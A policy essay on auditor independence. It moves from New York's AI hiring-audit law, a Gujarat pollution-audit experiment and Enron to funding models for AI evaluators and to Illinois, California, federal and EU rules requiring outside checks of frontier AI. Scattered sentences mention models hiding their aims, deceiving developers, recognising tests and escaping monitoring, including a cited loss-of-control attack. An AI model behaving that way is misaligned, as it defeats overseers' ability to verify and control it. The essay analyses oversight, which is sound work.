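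The employer usually chooses the auditor, though a vendor can commission an audit for its customers to use. The city does not approve auditors. An auditor cannot work for the employer or vendor, have a significant financial interest in either, or have helped to develop or use the tool. These rules still allow close relationships. Many of the auditors interviewed had worked with their clients before. Some also sold advice on preparing for an audit, or broader services such as ethics training and help with managing data. Two interviewees said this broader work was more profitable than helping companies with an audit. Some employers had another of their own departments do early audits, which the final rule clearly excludes.

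Two interviewees thought that the fee threatened auditors' independence, a problem that also affects auditors in other industries. Others defended close contact with clients, and one said that a client's records had to be put in order before a good audit was possible. That is a reasonable argument for letting somebody help the client, but a weaker one for letting the same firm then judge the results.

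An employer that expects a bad audit result can often avoid it without falsifying anything. It can give the tool's score slightly less weight so that the law no longer applies, look for a lenient auditor, or supply the records most likely to produce a good impact ratio. Frontier AI developers would have similar options under an audit law that let them decide which of their models it covered, select the auditor and control the evidence.

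### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

An agency that looked for violations could make avoidance riskier. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. It called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Most of the details here come from *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

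DCWP examined 32 companies that had published audits and found only one case of non-compliance, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. The Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations among the same companies, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. One company could account for several of these. The comparison excludes employers that published no audit.

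DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and complaining was difficult. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's telephone service for public inquiries, and most never reached DCWP. The service told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. DCWP had also made little use of the city's own technology experts.

Even a working telephone line would have limited use, because applicants who receive no notice may never learn that software rejected them. Regular checks by the city would work better. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found DCWP could but rarely did.

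DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, since an agency that seldom looks for violations is unlikely to find them. The lack of resources is a more persuasive explanation, because checking how thousands of employers weigh a score would take many skilled staff. DCWP fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology experts, monitor whether audits were up to date, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations.

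The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) now requires a study and public report on how these and other algorithmic tools affect employees. Since January 2026, Illinois law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An employer there can be liable for the discrimination itself, whereas Local Law 144 penalizes only a missing audit, publication or notice.

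### The case for the law

In the law's defense, it was the first of its kind. One interviewee, speaking to Groves and colleagues, compared it to "the first pancake", which usually turns out badly but has to come before the better ones. Most of the auditors they interviewed liked the law's aims but did not think it worked especially well.

The law has also changed what some employers do. An audit makes a company collect its records, measure its results and ask whether it needs the tool. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to comply with the law. This may not reduce discrimination, because the people who replace the software have biases too. Some auditors said the law had given staff a reason to question how their employers used AI, and a shared document to refer to.

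The law has also given the public some evidence. Employers previously had little reason to publish selection rates, and the big AI companies' own researchers have published very little on hiring. Even if the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected are unusually favourable, researchers can criticise their methods and compare tools.

Some of the weaknesses had understandable practical causes. The city has authority over local employers but may have none over a software vendor in another state. Regulators often let companies initially decide whether a rule applies to them, because checking everyone would be expensive. A narrow definition also spares employers from commissioning audits of software that barely affects their decisions. However, interviewees who knew how the rule was written told Groves and colleagues that vendors and large employers had also lobbied for a weaker definition.

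Several changes could improve the law while keeping its basic idea. Wright and colleagues propose covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result. They also want employers to submit audits in a standard format to one public collection. Groves and colleagues recommend standards and oversight for auditors, easier access to vendors' data, and possibly audit duties for the vendors themselves. The public collection would be the easiest of these changes to make, but it should also include a statement from each employer that considers its tool exempt, explaining why. Otherwise, a missing audit would be as hard to interpret as it is now.

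## Who pays the auditor

Employers in New York usually choose and pay the auditors who judge their hiring software, as audited companies do in most other industries. An auditor in this position may issue a false report even if the client never asks for one, because it can see that an honest report could lose it the client's business.

### What an honest report costs

In a hypothetical example, an auditor expects to earn $10 million from a client over the next five years. It finds a serious fault and thinks reporting it carries a 50% risk of losing the client, so reporting would cost it $5 million on average. A false clean report carries a 10% risk of a $20 million penalty, or $2 million on average. An auditor that cared only about money would issue the false report and expect to be $3 million better off.

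Honesty pays only if

risk of losing the client × value of the client < risk of being caught × penalty

A government could increase the expected penalty. With these numbers, it would have to raise the risk of being caught above 25% or the penalty above $50 million, and a small evaluator could not pay that much.

Central assignment instead reduces the auditor's expected loss from an honest report. If an outside body assigns auditors to clients, pays their fees, and ignores clients' complaints about unwelcome findings, an auditor no longer risks losing work over an honest report, while a false one still costs it $2 million. Even if clients kept some influence over future assignments, the auditor would still be better off financially reporting honestly, as long as an unfavorable report carried less than a 20% risk of losing the $10 million.

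The client could still offer a bribe, but it would have to be worth more than $2 million to the auditor. Bribes are also illegal and can leave evidence, whereas a company that hires its own auditor can decline to renew the contract.

### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested a similar change on factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The four economists ran it with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit by a firm that they hire and pay. The auditor is supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and smoke.

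The system already had safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban firms that cheated. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the required measurements would have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often did not take all the measurements.

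The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot, so the plant could not look for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
- **Payment from a central pool.** In the first year, every auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from money raised for the study. This was enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
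- **Repeat checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also checked some plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of the colleges' readings exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

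Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The improvement therefore did not come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at plants under the new system, on average by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

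The size of this fall is less certain than the effect on false reports, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the fall to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had histories of violations. They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300.

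### Which parts of the reform mattered

Random assignment, central payment, repeat checks and a flat fee nearly twice the usual price all started together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Pay for accuracy began a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported then rose sharply. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but it began for every plant under the new system at once, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison would give.

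Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If auditors got higher pay without repeat checks, they could keep the extra money and still invent their readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the checks. In the invented example, doubling the risk of being caught to 20% raises the cost of a false report to $4 million, but honesty still costs $5 million if the client does the hiring.

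Concern for reputation can sometimes make auditors stricter instead, because a company that wants to convince a bank or insurer may pay more for a strict auditor. The same economists found some evidence that more accurate auditors charged higher prices even in Gujarat, but false reporting was still widespread there.

They also warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and AI differs in several ways. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same instruments. It could also repeat a hacking test on a saved version of a model, if the developer kept that version and gave the team access. Checking a judgement about whether the model hides its aims would be much harder.

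AI also has fewer auditors to choose from. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Many of them specialise, so a simple lottery might assign biologists to test a model's hacking skills. A better system would choose at random from the auditors qualified for each test. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a client, which would suit audits of AI developers.

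In Gujarat, cleaner air and water depended on the regulator's power to close plants as well as on honest auditors. Even so, around 30% of plants submitted no audit each year, and the new system did not clearly reduce that share.

### Consulting fees at Enron

An auditor may earn more from a client than the audit fee. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. According to Koivula and Tlaie (2025) in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Andersen also earned millions of dollars from Enron in consulting fees, and it ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

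Suppose the auditor in the invented example also expects to make $10 million from consulting for the client, and would lose both contracts if the client left. An honest report would then cost the auditor $10 million, twice as much as before, while a false clean report would still cost only $2 million. Consulting also gives the client a less visible way to punish the auditor. Investors may ask why a company has changed auditors, but they are unlikely to notice if it stops buying advice.

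Enron is one scandal, so it can't show how often fees influence auditors. Credit ratings provide more systematic evidence. A study by Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose.

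After Enron and other scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created a nonprofit board to oversee the auditors of public companies. The board decides which firms can do this work, investigates them and can fine them. The Act also restricts the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit, and makes a committee of independent directors, not the managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. A firm generally cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked on its audit for that firm within the past year.

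These changes made false reports riskier and reduced the consulting income that an honest auditor could lose. But the audited company still pays the auditor and can replace it. Three former heads of the US securities regulator argued for making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In every auditing market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

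Similar restrictions in AI might affect Accenture, which Anthropic pays to evaluate its models and which also helps sell them. NPR found that neither company's announcement of the evaluation mentioned this possible conflict of interest.

### How AI evaluators support themselves

METR gets most of its funding from donations. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it lists foundations, wealthy individuals and the British government's AI Security Institute among its supporters. It also has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

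METR recently received $71 million in commitments, so it can displease a developer without losing a fee. Donors can also create bias, since people who fear an AI catastrophe might prefer to fund alarming findings. Having many different donors reduces that risk but may not remove it.

Independence is expensive because evaluators need to hire the same experts as developers do. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on fine details of how they train their models. METR therefore needs staff who might otherwise work for those developers. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies, but as a nonprofit, METR can't offer shares.

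METR accepts free use of companies' models, and calls the amount "significant". In a disclosure that NPR quoted, it acknowledged that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". No donor can buy access to a model that its developer wants to keep private, but a donor can replace the free computing. For example, the foundation Coefficient Giving gave the research institute Epoch AI $600,000 for computing in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

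METR's record shows how much it needs that access. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments up to September 2026, and METR did 19 of them in partnership with companies. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone can download. METR's *Updates* lists risk assessments and incident investigations among the projects that new donations will fund. A developer that shut METR out would make some of that work impossible and could indirectly make it harder for METR to raise money.

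Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks clients to pay the market rate because it wants evaluation to grow into an established industry. It refuses fees that depend on the result, and takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

There is a good case for charging, since it puts the cost on the companies that create the risk and does not depend on donors staying interested. Apollo's rules are sensible too, but they don't remove the conflict in the invented example, where the auditor's fee does not depend on the result either. That auditor loses money because the client can choose someone else next time. A firm with hundreds of clients could afford to lose one, but there are only a few frontier developers.

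Investors are another source of money. Vals AI, a company that tests how well models do professional work, raised $40 million in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 that year, according to CNBC. Its investors will presumably want it to make a profit. If developers pay for its tests, it will have the usual conflict of interest. If businesses choosing between models pay for them, it will have more reason to find faults, at least those that affect its customers.

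### Shares and job moves

Individual evaluators can have conflicts of interest even if their employer takes no money from AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some evaluators used to work at these companies and may still own shares they cannot yet sell. If an evaluator has $2 million in shares and a bad report lowers the price by 5%, the evaluator loses $100,000. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, a rule that is easy to apply to shares.

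Hopes of a future job are harder to detect, because an evaluator can want to work for a company without having applied. People also move from AI companies to evaluators. Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI in 2025 after complaining that its economic research had become advocacy, is now listed as METR staff. His experience could help METR understand OpenAI, but the company might reasonably doubt his impartiality if he evaluated it.

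Personal ties cause similar problems. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close relationships with company employees. It now has a policy for weighing an evaluator's skills against possible bias. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. Excluding everyone with a connection would therefore leave too few evaluators. It is more practical to disclose these connections and keep people with the closest ties off particular evaluations.

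### Disclosure and independence rules

Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also want waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A nonprofit modelled on the American accounting board would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

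Disclosure is the easiest of these to introduce, and some evaluators already disclose conflicts of interest and test conditions under a voluntary standard called AEF-1. NPR describes one such disclosure by SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five working days with Astra before release, but it got only four and had to narrow its assessment. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Readers could use the disclosure to judge how far to trust the results, but it did not give SecureBio more time.

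In the invented example, an honest report would still cost the auditor $5 million if disclosure were the only safeguard. Standard terms could reduce that loss, for instance by preventing a client from ending a five-year contract because of a bad report. That protection would weaken as the contract neared its end and the auditor began to hope for another. An oversight board would make false reports riskier. But the company would still control the money and could refuse access. Brundage and colleagues themselves call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

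### Pooled funds

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company on the spending figures Koivula and Tlaie used in 2025. Evaluators could work with the same company only for a set period.

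A fund makes it harder for one angry company to punish an evaluator. Suppose five companies contribute equally, and the auditor in the invented example expects its $10 million from the fund. An unfavorable report carries a 50% risk that the company concerned will leave, which would shrink the fund by a fifth. If the fund then cuts every evaluator's income by the same proportion, an honest unfavorable report costs the auditor $1 million on average, less than the $2 million cost of a false report.

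But the developers may all dislike the same strict evaluator. If all five threatened to leave the fund, an honest evaluation could again cost $5 million. The people running the fund would also know who paid for it, and Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to help start it. Compulsory contributions, or a large share of money from governments or charities, would make threats to leave less credible.

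Koivula and Tlaie say that evaluators need sufficient access and a protected way to report interference, and that companies should face penalties for retaliation. A voluntary fund could refuse to certify a company that broke these rules, but it could not force the company to open its records.

### A federal clearinghouse

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes the proposal closest to the Gujarat reform. A federal body would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. AI companies would fund the system through fees, but could choose whether to join.

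A company that joined the clearinghouse could no longer choose a lenient auditor, and an auditor's next assignment would not depend on pleasing the last client. The clearinghouse could also have a second auditor repeat a random sample of tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat. However, the companies with the most to hide would have the strongest reason not to join. If many stayed out or threatened to leave, the clearinghouse might lower its standards to keep its income.

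Government control carries a separate risk of political interference. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more exposed to partisan influence. It therefore wants agencies to oversee private auditors instead of doing all the technical work themselves. But the agency would still decide who could be an auditor and who got which audit, so a president could pressure it to protect a favoured company. Publishing the assignment rules and drawing lots among qualified auditors would make such interference easier to spot.

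| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator? | Who controls the money? | Does access depend on the company's goodwill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-paid evaluation | Company | Company | Yes |
| Donor-funded evaluation | Evaluator, with the company's consent for private access | Donors | Yes |
| Company-paid audit under Brundage and colleagues' rules | Company, on standard terms | Company | Yes, unless a law requires the audit |
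| Pooled fund | Fund | Fund, though companies may stop contributing | Yes, unless contributors accept binding terms |
| Federal clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse, from voluntary fees | Yes, at least in deciding whether to join |

Pooled funds and the clearinghouse address the conflict created by the fee much better than disclosure does. But METR already takes no fees from developers and still worries about its relationships with them, so changing who pays is not enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

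Customers and insurers could also give developers a financial reason to accept outside evaluation. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI they buy, with stricter requirements in areas such as health and defence. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge companies less if they undergo credible evaluations. They acknowledge that AI risks may be too large and widespread for this to work as it does in car insurance, and think it would need strong liability laws. A developer that sold little to governments and could do without insurance could still refuse evaluation.

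## Laws and bills that would require outside checks

A neutral fund can pay evaluators, but only a law can make an unwilling developer give them access. Illinois passed the first such law in the United States in 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July, and it requires large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's governor signed two related bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September.

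The federal FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent it to two committees the same day. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

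The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act both rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The table compares all four measures. "Operations" are the calculations a computer performs to train a model.

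| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits start in January 2028 | Law; IVO criteria due by January 2028, auditor registry by January 2029 | Bill in committee | Voluntary; tied to a binding law |
| Who is covered | Developers that use over 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million | Auditors and IVOs | Over 10²⁶ operations, plus, across three years, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending (audit), or $5 billion and $10 billion (IVO) | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
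| Who selects and pays the outsider | Developer | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer selects; Commerce Department to write rules on IVOs' funding | Developer |
| Guaranteed access | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | None | For IVOs, unredacted materials and records at any time | Adequate access to the model, information and time |
| What is published | Summary and redacted audit report | Auditors' registration details; IVOs report to the state on their methods and funding | Redacted audit report | Summary of the developer's risk report, where necessary |
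| What follows a failure | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Auditor or IVO can lose its status | Fines of up to $1 million a day; emergency orders | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for breaking the AI Act |

### What an Illinois auditor can find

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it measures and reduces catastrophic risk. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, which include following its own framework, but does not have to decide whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a framework promises a week of hacking tests before each release. The auditor should report a company that stops after three days, but a company that tests for the full week has complied even if a week is far too short. Because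 the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, the law gives developers a reason to write vague ones.

The developer and auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. These rules leave the main conflict in place, because the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. Illinois already makes large developers share the cost of administering the law. It could have avoided this conflict by collecting the auditors' fees in the same way and assigning the auditors itself, much as the researchers did in Gujarat.

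The auditor has a right to see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. But the developer can make the auditor work on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor without notes would struggle to defend a disputed finding. The law does not specify who settles disputes over which materials are "reasonably necessary", and refusing access is not on its list of punishable acts. The state's attorney general could argue that an audit without proper access does not count as an audit, but no court has ruled on this.

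Employees may know which records the auditor should request. But the Illinois law, like California's earlier law on frontier AI, does not list the auditor among those they can safely report a danger to.

The developer has 30 days to publish the report and must explain its redactions as far as secrecy permits. The report must describe what the auditor examined and any conflicts of interest among the auditor's staff, so readers should be able to tell if the audit relied only on company policies. Officials can also request the report, but the law entitles them only to a redacted version.

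The fines are small for a frontier developer. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $3 million in less than 25 minutes. A bad report could cost a developer much more in lost customers and lawsuits.

The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face attack is not known to have caused either. OpenAI would have had to report a similar attack only if it met another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control.

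### California's rules for auditors

California regulates AI auditors but does not require any developer to hire one, as the final text of SB 813 explicitly states (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework.

AB 1405 is stricter with auditors. From January 2029, they must register with the state before selling or conducting the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could apparently write a favorable report and apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit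 ends.

The Illinois and California laws would work better together, because Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors, while California will soon have official lists of auditors that few developers must use. Virginia may follow California. Its legislators have asked a state commission to recommend how to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

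### How an IVO would be licensed, hired and removed

California's officials have yet to write most of their rules, so the FRONTIER Act gives a clearer picture of how an IVO might work. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describe the process:

1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security writes the licensing rules within 180 days of the law's enactment. They must cover conflicts of interest and require IVOs to disclose where their money comes from.
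2. An organisation applies with a plan that describes its tests, its staff, any subcontractors, and how it would prescribe repairs and check that the developer made them.
3. The Under Secretary grants a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.
4. Each very large developer hires an IVO.
5. The IVO continuously assesses whether the developer's precautions are good enough. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
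6. The Under Secretary revokes the licence if the IVO's plan was misleading, if it did not follow the plan in important respects, if it lost its independence, or if its methods became obsolete. The IVO can also lose its licence if a model it verified turns out not to be safe enough.

California's version is looser. Applicants will describe their qualifications and methods, and the state can suspend or remove an independent verification organization (IVO) for reasons such as false statements, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. An IVO may charge the market rate to the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

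Unlike the Illinois auditor, the federal IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions are sufficient. The bill defines sufficient precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is better than leaving the decision to the developer, because it includes other people's losses. But a model could pass even if a cheap repair would make it much safer. In the earlier release example, releasing at once carried a 1% chance of $100 billion in harm, or $1 billion on average. If the model's benefits were worth $2 billion, an IVO could approve it immediately, although a month's work costing $200 million would have prevented $500 million of harm on average. The bill should also have the IVO check whether the developer has taken every precaution worth its cost.

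After an IVO's warning, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding of danger. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

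In the release example, a month's delay cost the company $200 million. An ordinary violation under the bill would cost at most $30 million over 30 days, so a company that cared only about money might pay the fine. Defying an emergency order for 30 days could cost $300 million, more than the delay would. But emergency orders would be too slow for an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which was over before OpenAI's alarms went off. They would be more useful for stopping a company from restarting the same work with the same faults.

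The bill also does not cover some developers. A company that spent $5 billion on training but had sold nothing would need neither an audit nor an IVO, because its revenue would be below $50 million. But a model can be dangerous before anyone buys it, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them, even if developers learned to build dangerous models more cheaply.

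### Fathom's case and the danger of lenient verifiers

California's SB 813 came from Fathom, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Under Fathom's model, the government decides what level of safety it wants, and private specialists work out how to test for it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed the idea in 2019, before Fathom existed, as a market of licensed private regulators.

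The strongest argument for this division is that AI changes faster than statutes. If models learn to recognise a standard test, an IVO can design another without waiting for the legislature. It can also pay more than a government agency to recruit scarce experts. Several IVOs can try different methods, and if one finds a better way to detect a model that hides its aims, the others can copy it. The FRONTIER Act encourages this by requiring IVOs to explain how their methods will keep up with the technology.

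But verifiers can also compete by being lenient. Suppose two licensed IVOs charge the same fee, but one requires a month of repairs for three in ten models and the other for one in ten. If a month's delay costs a developer $200 million, choosing the lenient IVO saves it an average of $40 million per model. The stricter IVO may lose its clients even if its judgements are better. Customers could reward the stricter one only if they could tell the two apart.

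The threat of losing a licence could counteract this. Suppose the auditor in the previous section's example has five clients, each worth $10 million. If it lost its licence when a false report was discovered, it would lose all five clients and pay the $20 million penalty, a total of $70 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, a false report would cost it $7 million on average, more than the $5 million cost of an honest one.

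This works only if officials are willing to revoke a licence. With few qualified IVOs, removing one could leave several developers without a verifier, so officials might hesitate. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that helped legislators with the state laws, is reassured by the collapse of Arthur Andersen after it approved Enron's accounts, but the risk of collapse did not stop Andersen from approving them.

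The FRONTIER Act has a better safeguard because it protects an IVO that reports faults truthfully. If a model fails, the IVO can keep its licence by showing that it reported the fault and recommended adequate repairs, and that the developer did not make them. But an overcautious IVO might report every conceivable fault and make the important ones hard to find.

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, would also report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry. That might expose lenient IVOs, but it would be simpler to reduce their incentive to be lenient. The Under Secretary could choose each developer's IVO at random from the qualified licence holders, or at least forbid developers from dismissing their IVO without official approval.

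### The EU's rules on outside evaluation

The EU Code comes closest to guaranteeing evaluators access to the models themselves. Companies that have signed it must normally have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk before releasing it. The company chooses the evaluators but must give them adequate access, information and time.

Two main exceptions let the company skip the outside tests: if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The second exception could matter a good deal while only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide. It also gives a reluctant company a reason not to search very hard, although the Code suggests keeping a public call for evaluators open for 20 working days.

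After release, companies must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. They also promise not to sue or retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and follow the company's rules for reporting faults. Those rules normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 working days. This promise is close to the safe harbor Longpre and colleagues wanted, and none of the American measures in the table has an equivalent.

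Companies send any available evaluators' reports to the EU's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary of the company's own risk report. Officials can therefore examine evidence that would be risky to publish, but the public has to trust the officials.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but can choose another way to show that it does. The possible fines are far larger than those in Illinois. A fine of 3% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion. The European Commission can impose such a fine only for a breach of the Act, so a company that departed from the Code could argue that it had complied in another way.

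### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The agreement's greatest advantage is speed. It needed no vote in Congress, and the companies signed it 15 months before the first Illinois audits are due. They can revise it as soon as a new kind of failure appears. The companies also have expertise that legislators lack, since the engineers who built a monitoring system know best which records would show that an agent had escaped.

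The accord also includes companies that have been less willing to accept outside checks. Meta had refused to sign the EU Code, and xAI had released a model without commissioning independent tests for dangerous abilities. Years of criticism did not lead either company to hire a serious auditor, but the accord could.

But a signatory can withdraw when keeping its promise becomes expensive, just as Anthropic changed its pledge to pause when competition increased. A company that falsely claimed to follow the accord might be sued for deceiving the public, which California has already accused OpenAI of doing with other assurances. A company that openly withdrew would avoid such a suit, so the accord is most useful as a stopgap until binding rules take effect.

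### Review by the National Security Agency

The proposed American AI Security Act would have the government do the testing itself. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November, according to MeriTalk, and the House referred it to two committees. Developers would have to let the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, test the models the bill covers before release, and give it information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon.

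The agency would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30. A developer could generally release the model only after following the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. A June executive order already invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners, but participation is voluntary.

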